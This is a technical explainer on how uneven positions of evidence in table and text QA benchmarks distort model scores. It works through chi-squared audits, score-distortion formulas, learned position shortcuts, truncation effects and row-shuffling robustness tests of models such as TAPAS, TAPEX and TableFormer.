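Suppose a dataset has 300 questions, each with one evidence row, about tables whose rows divide evenly into thirds. An audit finds that the evidence row is in the top third for 165 questions, the middle third for 75 and the bottom third for 60. An even spread would give 100 in each. Suppose also that in a log of user questions, 50% have their evidence in the top third, 30% in the middle and 20% at the bottom.

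| Region | Questions found | Expected from an even spread | Expected from the user log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 165 | 100 | 150 |
| Middle | 75 | 100 | 90 |
| Bottom | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The chi-squared test measures how far a set of counts is from what a reference predicts. For each region, take the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, square it and divide by E, then add up the results:

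χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For an even spread, χ² is (65² + 25² + 40²) / 100, or 64.5. With three regions the test has two degrees of freedom, because the total and any two counts determine the third. If the questions were drawn evenly from the regions, χ² would exceed 5.99 only one time in twenty, and would reach 64.5 or more about once in 10¹⁴ tries. Against the user log, χ² is 1.5 + 2.5 + 0, or 4.0, and chance would produce a value at least that large about 14% of the time. The questions are therefore far from evenly spread, but their distribution is quite close to that of the questions these users ask.

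Chi-squared grows with the size of the dataset, so it is a poor measure of how large a skew is. With 30,000 questions, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant. A more useful figure is the share of questions that would have to move to another region to match the reference. That share is 65 of 300 here, or 22%, and 15 of 300 for the user log, or 5%.

The expected counts have to come from the actual tables. If every table had ten rows, divided into regions of three, four and three, an even spread would give 90, 120 and 90 questions, and χ² would rise from 64.5 to 89.4. When tables differ in length, the auditor calculates the expected count for each region by taking the fraction of the table's rows in that region for each question and adding these fractions up.

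Breaking the total down by annotator may change the conclusion. Suppose one annotator wrote 100 of the 300 questions, with 85 in the top third, 10 in the middle and 5 at the bottom. The other annotators' 200 questions then split into 80, 65 and 55, which gives a χ² of 4.75, below the usual threshold. The dataset as a whole is still skewed, but the remedy is to replace one person's questions, and new instructions for everyone might achieve little. Small differences between annotators need caution because, among 40 people with no preference, about two would cross the one-in-twenty threshold by chance.

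The other useful breakdown is by table length. An annotator who uses only the first three rows, and uses them equally, will put a third of the questions about a six-row table in the middle region. In tables with nine or more rows, all of the questions will be in the top region, and in a thirty-row table they will all be in the top tenth. A skew that grows with table length in this way suggests that annotators stop after a fixed number of rows. Long tables may need to be divided into finer regions than thirds to show this growth.

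### Questions that share a table or an annotator

The chi-squared test assumes that every question is an independent observation. Questions about the same table usually aren't independent, because one person often writes several at a sitting and may take them all from the visible rows. Three questions about the top rows of one table are therefore weaker evidence of a general habit than one question about the top rows of each of three tables.

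*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem for accuracy scores. DROP, the numerical reasoning test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller allowed for questions that share a passage, the standard error of a model's score was 3.05 times the usual figure. The ratio was only 1.10 for RACE-H, a set of school reading tests with about three questions per passage.

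Miller's formula also works for an audit. Let s be 1 for a question in the top third and 0 for any other, so that the average, s̄, is the top third's share. The adjusted standard error is

SE = √( SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

where SE₀ is the usual standard error, n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j about the same table. If questions about the same table tend to fall in the same region, the sum is positive and the error grows.

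Suppose the 300 questions in the example came from 100 tables with three questions each, and the three were always in the same region. There would be only 100 independent observations, χ² would fall from 64.5 to 21.5, and the 95% confidence interval for the top third's share would widen from 49–61% to 45–65%. The skew would still be clear. But suppose instead that the questions came from 20 annotators who wrote 15 each, and each annotator kept to one region. With 11 annotators at the top, 5 in the middle and 4 at the bottom, χ² would be 4.3, which is too little evidence to say that annotators in general prefer the top, even though this dataset plainly has more questions there.

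In less extreme cases, the auditor can resample by table. The auditor draws tables at random from the dataset, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, and includes all the questions about a table each time it is drawn. Resampling single questions would repeat the original mistake of treating questions about the same table as independent. The auditor then computes the top third's share and repeats this process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues used the same method in their study of table errors, with 10,000 rounds over 24 source tables for one analysis and 20,000 rounds over 29 basic tasks for another.

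If each annotator worked on many tables, it makes sense to resample by annotator as well and report the wider interval. Neither method is reliable with only a few groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the standard error formulas for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, including those with grouped questions, and uses a Bayesian model of the groups instead. With five annotators, it is probably best to report each person's counts and let readers judge.

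### The first three and last two rows of WikiTableQuestions

*ROBUT* contains the most specific published remark about row positions in a well-known table benchmark. Before testing how models cope with shuffled rows, the paper found in preliminary work that answers in WikiTableQuestions often come from the first three or last two rows. It suggests this is because annotators are more likely to write questions about either end of a table.

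They may be right, but they give no count, and "often" is hard to interpret without one. If annotators chose rows at random, those five rows would supply half of the answers in a ten-row table. They would supply 62.5% at the dataset's minimum of eight rows, 25% at 20 rows and 10% at 50 rows. The expected share for the whole dataset is the average of 5/n over its questions, where n is the number of rows in the table. Using the average table length instead would give the wrong answer. If half the questions concerned ten-row tables and half forty-row tables, dividing five by the average length of 25 rows would give 20%, but the expected share would be 31%.

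Sorting could also produce the pattern. In the medal table, the nations with the most gold, silver and bronze medals are in rows 1, 2 and 3, and those with the fewest are in rows 10, 10 and 9. All six answers are therefore near the top or bottom, although each question requires the whole table and the annotator need not have favoured any part of it. The medal table is invented, but much the same will happen in any sorted table whose columns tend to rise and fall together. WikiTableQuestions has many superlative questions, so auditors would have to analyse these separately before attributing the skew to annotators.

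There appears to be no published histogram of row positions for WikiTableQuestions, even though researchers have used the dataset for more than a decade. For WikiSQL, Lin and colleagues suspect that answers tend to be near the top, partly because models that cut off the ends of long tables still answered many questions about them. This evidence is indirect, since a table slightly over the limit loses only a few rows. A histogram with at least ten bars would show the spread directly. The mean position would be a poor substitute. If the answers in a set of ten-row tables were split equally among rows 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the mean would be 0.44, close to the 0.5 of an even spread, even though rows 4 to 8 had no questions.

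### Answer positions in text

Text datasets are easier to audit because many record where each answer starts. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* gives the starting character for the 92,749 answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

| Answer starts at character | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 21,220 | 22.9% |
| 100–200 | 16,527 | 17.8% |
| 200–300 | 13,667 | 14.7% |
| 300–400 | 11,514 | 12.4% |
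| 400–500 | 10,089 | 10.9% |
| 500–3,120 | 20,384 | 22.0% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because neighbouring groups overlap at their edges. The first hundred characters contain more than twice as many answers as the fifth hundred, which looks like a strong preference for the beginning.

But these positions are not adjusted for passage length. The passages range from 20 to 653 words, so only some have a 450th character. Suppose half the passages in a dataset had 300 characters and half had 900, with one answer placed at random in each. The first hundred characters would then contain four times as many answers as the fifth hundred, even if the annotators had no preference for early text.

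Hofstätter and colleagues, who measured positions as a fraction of the passage, found a more even spread in SQuAD 2.0. They counted every place where an answer's words matched the passage, so repeated words may have evened out the spread a little. Ko and colleagues found 32% of answers in the first sentence of passages in the original SQuAD, which suggests that some preference for the beginning is real, but much of the slope in the character counts probably comes from passage length.

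Raw row numbers have the same problem. Every table has a row 1, but only long tables have a row 30, so row 1 will get more questions even if annotators choose rows at random.

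## How a position skew changes a score

Uneven coverage changes a score only when a model is better at questions about some regions than others. The regions with too many questions then count for too much.

### The distortion formula

Suppose each question belongs to one region, with questions about the whole table in a group of their own. Let w_r be the share of the benchmark's questions in region r, u_r the share that the reference distribution gives it, and a_r the model's accuracy there. The score is the average of the regional accuracies, weighted by the shares:

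score = Σ w_r a_r

With the reference shares, the score would be Σ u_r a_r. The distortion is the difference between the two:

distortion = Σ (w_r − u_r) a_r

Both sets of shares add up to 1, so the differences w_r − u_r add up to 0. If the model is equally accurate in every region, the sum is that accuracy times 0, and even an extreme skew does not change the score. Some current models are nearly this consistent across regions in English text, though *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the accuracy of one of them varied noticeably more in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish.

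The formula also gives an upper limit on the distortion. Moving one question to another region changes its expected score by at most the gap between the model's best and worst regions. The distortion therefore can't exceed that gap times the share of questions that would have to move to match the reference. In the earlier example of 300 questions, 22% would have to move to give an even spread. If a model's accuracy differed by 10 points between its best and worst regions, its score could be off by about 2 points at most.

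The formula applies whatever the reason accuracy varies by row, such as a position effect in the model or harder questions about lower rows. But it assumes that any questions added to a thinly covered region would be about as hard as the ones already there.

### Two models that change places

Suppose a benchmark's makers wanted its questions spread evenly across table rows, but 60% are about the top third of its tables, 25% about the middle third and 15% about the bottom third. Two invented models have the following accuracies.

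| Model | Top | Middle | Bottom | Score on the benchmark | Score with even coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% | 70.5% | 63.3% |
| B | 60% | 66% | 72% | 63.3% | 66.0% |

Model A's score on the benchmark is 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.50, or 0.705. With even coverage, its score would be the plain average of the three accuracies, about 0.633. The skew raises A's score by 7.2 points and lowers B's by 2.7, so A leads by 7.2 points instead of trailing by 2.7.

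Even a much milder skew would hide B's advantage. The two models tie when about 41% of the questions are in the top third, 31% in the middle and 28% at the bottom, a spread many people would call roughly even.

If the benchmark instead matched the user log from the earlier example, with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, A would score 68.0% and B 64.2%. A is the better model for those users, but the skewed benchmark exaggerates its lead.

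A skew changes the ranking of models only if they have different strengths. If they are weak in the same regions, it moves all their scores in the same direction. Something close to this happened in *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge the urgency of medical cases. Giving its four urgency levels equal weight lowered every model's accuracy but left the ranking broadly stable.

Other benchmarks are less stable. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) repeatedly drew sets of 1,000 questions from a large pool, using four mixes of subjects, and tested 15 models on them. On average, a model's accuracy varied between the mixes by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 points in Korean. Almost 30% of model pairs swapped places between science questions and questions on art and sports. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) gave different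 weights to the questions in four major benchmarks. Performance shifted by up to 10%, and some of the 14 models moved as many as five places in the ranking.

None of these experiments concerned table rows, and accuracy may vary less between the top and bottom of a table than between science and sports questions. But the experiments do show that changing the mix of questions can produce score differences as large as those often seen between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

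### Three routes from skew to score

In the example, the models' accuracies were fixed and only the weighting of the test set skewed the score. This can happen to any model, regardless of its training. A preference for top rows can also affect the accuracies themselves. A model trained on top-heavy data may learn the shortcut of looking for answers near the top. A table may also be too long for the model's input, in which case software usually cuts off the end and keeps the top rows.

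In the formula, weighting changes w_r, while shortcuts and truncation change a_r. A top-heavy test set also makes shortcuts and truncation harder to notice, because it contains few questions about the lower rows.

### Training on answers from a single sentence

In the classic 2020 experiment on learned shortcuts, Ko and colleagues trained models only on SQuAD questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage. They also made similar training sets for answers in the second sentence, the third and so on.

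The researchers trained BERT, XLNet (another language model of the time) and BiDAF (an older neural network) on the first-sentence set. All three models predict where in the passage the answer starts and ends. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models on a random sample of SQuAD of equal size. They then tested all the trained models on SQuAD's 10,570 ordinary development questions. The scores below measure word overlap with the correct answer (F1), where 100 is perfect.

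| Model | Random sample, all questions | First-sentence training, all questions | First-sentence training, answer in first sentence | First-sentence training, answer elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 70.5 | 27.9 | 72.9 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 85.1 | 37.5 | 85.8 | 12.1 |
| XLNet | 88.3 | 45.3 | 87.2 | 16.8 |

BERT's result is a good check of the score formula, which works for any measure that is an average over questions. The model scored 85.8 on the 3,637 development questions (34.4%) with their answer in the first sentence and 12.1 on the rest, so the formula gives an overall score of 0.344 × 85.8 + 0.656 × 12.1 = 37.5. The same model would have scored about 27 if only 20% of the answers had been in the first sentence, and 85.8 if all of them had been. BERT trained on the whole of SQuAD scored 88.7 on the first-sentence questions, so nearly all of the failure would have gone unnoticed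 on a test set as skewed as the training set.

The shortcut also appeared when the training answers came from later sentences. BERT's overall score was 43.1 after training on second-sentence answers, 52.9 for the third sentence, 58.0 for the fourth and 66.7 for later ones. Ko and colleagues attribute the improvement to blurred sentence boundaries. The fourth sentence starts at a different word in each passage, so its position is a less precise cue.

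### The remedies Ko and colleagues tried

Two simple changes to the training passages recovered most of the loss. Cutting every passage to its first sentence raised BERT's overall score from 37.5 to 81.2, and shuffling the sentences raised it to 81.9. Ko and colleagues did not consider either change a solution, because a model can't learn to combine sentences properly from truncated or shuffled passages.

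Other attempted remedies changed how the models learned. BERT receives a number for each word's position, and one remedy replaced these numbers with random ones that still increased through the passage. Another, entropy regularisation, pushed BERT to keep a similar amount of information about every word, regardless of its position.

The most successful remedy gave the model a partner during training, which knew only where answers usually occur. The combined prediction was

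p̂_i = softmax(log p_i + g × log b_i)

Here p_i is the model's own probability that the answer starts (or ends) at word i, and log b_i is a score for that position, based on how often the training answers fall there. The softmax function rescales the results to add up to 1. Because the partner already favours the first sentence, the model gains little by learning to do the same and has to learn from the content instead. At test time, the researchers used the model without the partner.

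They based the partner on how often answers appeared either at each word position or in each sentence. They either fixed its weight, g, at 1 or let the model learn it. These are BERT's scores after training on answers found in the first sentence.

| Remedy | Answer in first sentence | Answer elsewhere | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| Random position numbers | 80.7 | 34.6 | 50.5 |
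| Entropy regularisation | 86.2 | 15.7 | 40.0 |
| Word frequencies, fixed weight | 87.1 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Word frequencies, learned weight | 86.6 | 13.4 | 38.6 |
| Sentence frequencies, fixed weight | 87.1 | 18.7 | 42.2 |
| Sentence frequencies, learned weight | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |

The size of the weight g probably explains the gap between the last two rows. The researchers set log b_i to 1 in the first sentence and 0 elsewhere. A fixed weight of 1 multiplies the odds of a first-sentence word by only about 2.7, so learning the shortcut still helps the model a lot. The learned weight averaged 7.42, which multiplies the odds by about 1,700.

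The same remedy raised XLNet's overall score from 45.3 to 79.2 and BiDAF's from 27.9 to 62.8. It worked less well on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, where BERT scored 28.0 after training on first-sentence answers and 44.5 with the remedy, compared with 69.9 after training on the full dataset.

These findings concern training sets in which every answer is in the same place, which no annotators' habit would produce. The unmodified SQuAD training data has a moderate skew, with 32% of answers in the first sentence. BERT trained on it showed no visible shortcut, scoring 88.7 on first-sentence questions and 88.6 on the rest.

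### A skewed test that rewards the shortcut

A more recent experiment shows the combined effect of shortcuts and test weighting. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, trained retrievers, which are models that search a collection for documents relevant to a query. They started from eight language models and trained four versions of each on about 41,000 examples. Depending on the version, the relevant passage was always at the beginning of the document, always in the middle, always at the end, or spread evenly across the three.

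Every model came to favour the position it had trained on. The researchers then tested the retrievers on three standard datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right documents are nearer the top of the results. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Test set | Where the evidence lies | Trained on beginnings | Trained on an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Mostly near the beginning | 0.491 | 0.357 |
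| HotpotQA | Mostly near the beginning | 0.338 | 0.284 |
| SciFact | More widely spread | 0.351 | 0.393 |
| Average | | 0.393 | 0.345 |

Choosing by the average would favour the retrievers trained on beginnings, but on a version of SQuAD that reports results by answer position, the evenly trained retriever had the higher mean score for all eight models. This matches the invented example of models A and B, except that these systems are real and a skewed training set created the difference in their strengths.

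### Why a skewed training split matters less now

When Ko and colleagues ran their experiment, researchers usually fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on a benchmark's training questions before testing it. The same annotators had often written both the training and test questions, so a model could learn their habits and score higher on the test as a result.

Researchers now often give a general-purpose model the table and the question in a prompt, with no further training. *TABVERSE* (2026), a table benchmark, tests models this way, without worked examples. A model can't learn the skew from a training split it never trained on, though its developers may have included the dataset, or others like it, in its general training.

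Ko and colleagues also expected less trouble from models that write out an answer instead of pointing to its position, but that seems too optimistic where fine-tuning is involved. In *PERK*, Chen, Romanou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Qwen-2.5 model, which writes its answers, to find the right document in a long list of software documents. Accuracy dropped to nearly zero when the right document was always in the same place during training and somewhere else in the test.

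Milder versions occur with ordinary training data. *LongCrafter* (2026) compared models fine-tuned on several datasets of long texts. Some models stayed almost perfect wherever the relevant document was, but one fell to about 71% and another to 40% as the document moved later. The datasets differ in many ways, so position may not be the whole explanation. Still, anyone planning to fine-tune a model on a table dataset has good reason to check both the training and test splits for position skew.

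### When the bottom of the table never reaches the model

Truncation affects models whether or not anyone fine-tunes them. Software usually turns a table into text row by row, and a model accepts only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). If the text is too long, the simplest solution is to drop the end.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it receives the rows it needs, but software removes the bottom third of every table and the model never correctly guesses answers from the missing rows. It would score 68% on the benchmark with shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, and 53.3% on one with even coverage. The skewed benchmark would therefore show less than half the drop in score that truncation causes under even coverage.

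Among earlier table models, TAPAS accepted only 512 tokens and TAPEX only 1,024. Lin and colleagues calculated that 44.9% of the test questions in WikiTableQuestions exceed 512 tokens when combined with their tables, and 18.1% exceed 1,024. Gemmell and Dalton (2023) report in *Generate, Transform, Answer* that tables often exceed 1,024 tokens at 40 to 50 rows.

Lin and colleagues tested how much these models' scores depended on the position of the answers. On WikiSQL, TAPEX was right 90.8% of the time when the table fitted within its input limit and 58.2% of the time when it didn't. They then moved the rows and columns containing the answers to the bottom right of each table. Accuracy fell only to 89.1% on the tables that fitted, but to 23.6% on those that were too long. More than half of TAPEX's accuracy on long tables had therefore depended on the answers' original positions.

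The overall score fell much less, from 87.7% to 82.8%, because only 9.7% of the questions involved tables over the limit. Those questions account for about 3.4 of the 4.9 points lost. A benchmark of mainly short tables can hide the effect of truncation even if its questions are evenly spread over the rows.

Some failures on long tables have causes other than truncation. Gemmell and Dalton found that accuracy on WikiTableQuestions started to fall well before 40 rows, when most tables still fitted without truncation. Beyond 50 rows, accuracy was about 40% lower than on small tables. Some of the questions needed only the top rows, which probably kept it from falling further.

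Truncation can also change how models rank, because their input limits differ. *How Robust are the Tabular QA Models for Scientific Tables?* (2024) tested models on tables from scientific papers, together with captions and descriptions. About a third of the inputs were too long for TAPAS, compared with 6% for TAPEX and the related model OmniTab. This explained almost all of TAPAS's unusually large drop in performance. If the questions had mostly concerned the top rows, TAPAS would probably have scored closer to the other models.

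Current models accept far longer inputs, but some tables have grown too. *TableRouter* (Bolourani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on tables of up to 200,000 rows. Keeping roughly the first 24,000 tokens gave accuracies of 13.5% to 23.4%. Using a similar amount of space for rows that shared words with the question gave only 16.8% to 25.3%. The paper's own method, which can also calculate totals and averages from the whole table, reached 30.9% to 41.8%. Selecting better rows is not enough for such calculations, since an exact average may depend on thousands of rows.

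Software can also hide lower rows from a model that works in several steps. The system in *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) shows its model only the first 20 rows of the current table after each operation. The model can filter the table to see other rows, but it must choose the right operation before seeing them.

Benchmark makers can limit the possible damage by reporting how much of the evidence lies beyond common cut-off points. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) does this for a task in which models build tables from long documents. Overall, 8.1% of the correct cells first appear after 128,000 tokens, compared with 19.0% in the financial documents.

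*TABVERSE* leaves out any question whose table is too long for a given model and reports how many questions remain. This avoids penalising a model for rows it never received. But the score then covers only the tables that fit, so two models with different limits may be scored on different sets of questions.

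## Testing models by moving the rows

A position skew changes a score only if a model's accuracy differs between regions of the table. The benchmark's own questions don't measure those differences reliably, because questions about the bottom rows may be harder for reasons unrelated to position. A better method is to keep each question and move its evidence within the table. In the medal table, Hestria is in row 8. If a model gives Hestria's gold medals correctly when that row is at the top and wrongly when it is at the bottom, the difference is a model position effect and can't be due to the question's difficulty.

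### Filter, shuffle, move, delete

The tester first removes questions that depend on row order, such as "Which nation comes after Dravia?", and tables whose rows make sense only in sequence, such as those with running totals or a cell containing "as above". If these items stay in the test, a model that reads the shuffled table correctly will appear to have failed.

The next step is to shuffle all the rows below the header and ask the same questions again. Each row keeps its contents, so Belmora still has 12 gold medals wherever its row lands. Shuffling is easy because the tester doesn't need to know which rows contain the evidence, and it works for questions about the whole table. It shows whether a model depends on row order, but not which positions the model handles best. It also destroys any sorting, which may affect the model's answers as much as the new positions do.

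To find the direction of the effect, the tester moves only the evidence rows and leaves the others in order. *FREB-TQA* moves the row that contains the answer to a random place in the top, middle or bottom third of the table. The method suits lookup questions but can't test superlative questions, whose evidence is the whole table. A moved row can also look out of place, as Hestria's row, with 3 gold medals, would above Arvania's, with 14.

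The last step, a kind of partial-input baseline, is to delete the evidence. A model that relies on the table should then fail or reply that the answer is missing. Any right answers must come from elsewhere, such as the model's training data, a lucky guess or clues in the remaining rows. This step can show which questions a model answers without the evidence, but not whether the evidence's position affects its answers.

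### Counting the answers that change

Two measures summarise the results. The exact-match difference is the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it, so a negative value is a fall. The variation percentage, which Yang, Gupta and colleagues (2022) used in *TABLEFORMER*, is the share of questions on which the model switches between right and wrong. If C2W is the number of answers that go from correct to wrong, W2C the number that go from wrong to correct, and N the number of questions, then

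exact-match difference = (W2C − C2W) / N

variation percentage = (C2W + W2C) / N

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After a shuffle, 15 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become right, which leaves 65 right. The exact-match difference is −5 points, but the variation percentage is 25%. The exact-match difference matters more for a leaderboard, while the variation percentage matters more to someone who needs an answer to one particular question.

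The variation percentage is a lower limit on how many answers change, as Yang and colleagues note, because it does not count changes from one wrong answer to another. It can also overstate position effects, because many language models produce their answers partly at random and some answers would change even if the table stayed the same. Running the model twice on the original table gives a baseline for these random changes.

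*ROBUT* introduces a third measure, robustness accuracy, which is the share of originally correct answers that remain correct after the change. In the example, this is 55 of 70, or 79%.

### Early results from shuffled tables

In 2018, *Did the Model Understand the Question?* tested Neural Programmer, a model that turns a question into a short program and runs it on the table. This was the model that found the nation with the most gold medals by taking the first row. Its accuracy on WikiTableQuestions fell from 33.5% with the original tables to 23% with altered ones. When given an empty question, the model still produced a program, which depended on the kind of table. For medal tables, the program tended to include a step that leaves out the last row, which is often a total. On average, 36.9% of the operations the model chose for real questions matched those it chose for an empty one.

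The 10.5-point drop may overstate the effect of row order. The altered tables came from a 2016 project by Pasupat and Liang on inferring programs from answers, and they may differ from the originals in other ways too.

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues ran a cleaner test for *ROBUT*. They excluded questions about absolute position, shuffled the rows of WikiTableQuestions tables and compared five models on 7,636 pairs of original and shuffled examples. For GPT-3, they used a random sample of 200. The figures are percentages.

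| Model | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, shuffled | Right answers that stayed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAS | 48.0 | 40.6 | 74.8 |
| TableFormer | 51.0 | 50.9 | 97.0 |
| TAPEX | 56.9 | 45.7 | 71.7 |
| OmniTab | 60.6 | 51.2 | 77.8 |
| GPT-3 | 42.9 | 38.5 | 90.2 |

TAPEX lost 11.2 points, but more of its answers changed than that net loss indicates. It kept 71.7% of its right answers (last column), so about 16 in every 100 questions went from right to wrong. About 5 in 100 went from wrong to right.

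Shuffling also changed the ranking. TAPEX was 5.9 points ahead of TableFormer on the original tables and 5.2 points behind on the shuffled ones. OmniTab's lead over TableFormer shrank from 9.6 points to 0.3.

GPT-3's result is harder to interpret because the sample was small and the researchers used a temperature of 0.7, which makes a model's output vary from run to run. Some of its answers may have changed because of this variation rather than because the rows moved.

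### Why TableFormer hardly changes

TAPAS, the model on which TableFormer builds, reads a table as a sequence of tokens, each numbered by its position in the sequence, its row and its column. Training can therefore link certain answers to certain row numbers. Yang and colleagues give an example with two songs, one 5:02 long and the other 5:00. When they asked for the longest, TAPAS chose the 5:00 song, which was in the last row. When they moved the 5:02 row to the end, TAPAS answered correctly. They suspect that it had learned from the training data to look for the longest item near the end.

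TableFormer receives no row or column numbers, and its position numbers start again in every cell. What it gets instead is information about how pieces of the input are related. Models of this type compute an attention score for each pair of tokens, which controls how much one token affects the model's representation of the other. TableFormer adds a term to that score:

score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + b

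The model computes the vectors qᵢ and kⱼ from tokens i and j, and d is the dimension of these vectors. The added term, b, is one of 13 learned numbers. Which one is used depends on the relation between the tokens, such as whether they are in the same row, or whether one is a cell and the other its column header. Swapping rows 2 and 8 changes none of these relations. Belmora is still in the same row as its 12 gold medals, so the scores don't change.

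On SQA, a dataset of linked questions about tables, shuffling rows and columns lowered the smaller TAPAS model's accuracy from 61.1% to 57.4%, with a variation percentage of 14.0%. The corresponding TableFormer model stayed at 66.7%, with a variation percentage of 0.2%. TableFormer was slightly less stable in *ROBUT*, where 3% of its correct answers became wrong. Truncation may cause these remaining changes, since shuffling changes which rows of a long table get cut off.

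A model with this design receives no information about row order, so it can't reliably distinguish the first row from the last and should do badly on questions about position, which *ROBUT* left out of its shuffling test. Even so, the best TableFormer scored 52.6% on the ordinary WikiTableQuestions test set, compared with 50.4% for the equivalent TAPAS.

The size of the effect also depended on the task. Shuffling the rows lowered TAPAS's score by only 0.8 to 1.4 points on TabFact, where a model judges whether a statement about a table is true, compared with 3.7 to 6.5 points on SQA.

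### Moving a single row

Shuffling every row doesn't show whether models do better with evidence at the top or the bottom. *FREB-TQA* tested this in 2024 on six systems, including TAPAS, TAPEX, OmniTab and GPT-3.5. It used lookup questions from four datasets and repeated the random changes five times. Accuracy fell further as the answer's row moved down the table. For some systems, moving that row to the top raised accuracy above its level on the original tables.

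Truncation can't explain this pattern. The test included only tables short enough for TAPAS, which has the smallest input limit of the six systems, so every system received every row. But the results are averages over four datasets of very different sizes. WikiSQL supplied most of the questions and TAT-QA only 114, so a few questions from the smaller datasets can have a large influence on the averages.

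The two benchmarks gave different results on which kind of model is most sensitive to order. TAPEX had the largest fall in *ROBUT*, but in *FREB-TQA* it was among the steadiest, and shuffling rows and columns most affected general language models such as GPT-3.5. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. *ROBUT* included comparisons, which are easier to shortcut when the table is sorted, and tables too long for TAPEX. TAPEX's score would have fallen less on a test with only lookups in short tables.

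For questions that need reasoning, *FREB-TQA* tested for the sorting shortcut more directly. It moved the evidence rows to random places and compared questions containing words such as "highest" or "lowest" with the rest. If a model finds the highest value by going to the first or last row, its answers to the comparison questions should change more often. For TAPAS, the variation percentage was 11.0% on comparison questions and 4.0% on others. For Meta's open language model Llama 2, the figures were 17.1% and 12.9%. The other four systems had gaps of 0.2 to 1.4 points. The paper treats all six gaps as evidence of shortcuts, but with 1,562 questions in total, the four small ones could easily be due to chance.

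### What remains after the evidence is gone

One version of the deletion test in *FREB-TQA* removed only the cells needed for the answer, and the other replaced the whole table with a single cell containing "None". These are the accuracies on reasoning questions from WikiTableQuestions, in per cent.

| System | Full table | Evidence cells removed | No table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPEX | 52.3 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
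| OmniTab | 58.1 | 12.6 | 7.8 |
| TAPAS | 47.0 | 8.2 | 2.8 |
| Binder | 45.7 | 11.6 | 6.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.1 | 16.5 | 7.0 |
| Llama 2 | 35.9 | 11.9 | 7.4 |

The models lose most of their accuracy when the cells containing the evidence are removed, as they should. GPT-3.5 kept the most, and it did more than twice as well with the damaged table as with no table. The remaining cells can narrow down the answer. If someone deleted Belmora's gold medal count from the medal table, a reader could still infer from the sort order that it was between 10 and 14. Some of the removed cells may also have been unnecessary, since the annotators who checked these labels agreed only moderately.

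Of the 539 reasoning questions in TAT-QA, TAPEX answered only 52 (9.7%) correctly with the full table, but it still answered 29 (5.4%) correctly after the evidence was removed. OmniTab went from 54 correct answers to 33. In every case where either model was still right, the answer was "2019".

This is an answer cue unrelated to rows. Both models probably learned to answer "2019" because it was a common answer in the financial training data. A shuffling test would not have found the problem, because a model that answered "2019" to everything would have a variation percentage of zero and appear perfectly robust.

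The opposite experiment keeps only the evidence, which helps to separate a model's ability to find the right cells from its ability to reason about them. When *FREB-TQA* cut WikiTableQuestions tables down to the cells needed for the calculation, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 51.7%, while TAPEX's rose only from 47.6% to 48.0%. If row position affects accuracy by making the evidence harder to find, it would therefore matter much more for GPT-3.5 than for TAPEX on these questions.

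### Newer models and faulty tables

The preference for top rows does not hold for every newer model. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave three language models tables with errors, such as missing values or inconsistent formats, and asked them to list the rows whose errors could affect the answer to a question. For each of 60 combinations of table and question, the researchers moved the faulty rows as a block through five positions, with three arrangements of the other rows. The table gives the percentage of trials in which a model found every relevant row.

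| Model | First fifth | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 61.1 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 47.8 | 60.6 | 58.9 | 56.7 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 43.9 | 52.8 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 60.6 |

All three models did better with errors at the end of the table than at the beginning. But much of the improvement came between the first fifth and the second, and MiniMax-M2.5 did not improve after that. The models seem to have had particular trouble with errors at the very top, which is slightly different from preferring the bottom.

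The gap between the first and last fifths shrank when the models could inspect the table by running Python code, from 11.7 to 7.2 points for Qwen Plus, from 11.6 to 5.0 for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 16.7 to 3.3 for GPT-5 Mini. Code can check a whole column the same way regardless of row order, although the model still has to decide what to check.

These figures measure how often models found errors, and the same pattern might not appear in their answers to ordinary questions. A model can miss a faulty row and still answer correctly, or find it and handle it badly. In a separate experiment, marking the errors made little clear difference to the models' accuracy, but repairing them raised accuracy by 39.0 to 59.1 points when the models used code.

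### Evidence that is spread out

For questions with several evidence rows, the distance between the rows can matter as well as their position. Zhang and colleagues tested this by spreading out the faulty rows while keeping their average position the same. Compared with the most compact layout, the widest lowered the rate of complete discovery without code by 16.2 points for Qwen Plus, 9.6 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 7.9 for GPT-5 Mini. Missing even one row counts as a failure on this measure. Qwen Plus still found 77.0% of the relevant rows on average in the widest layout, compared with 81.8% in the most compact.

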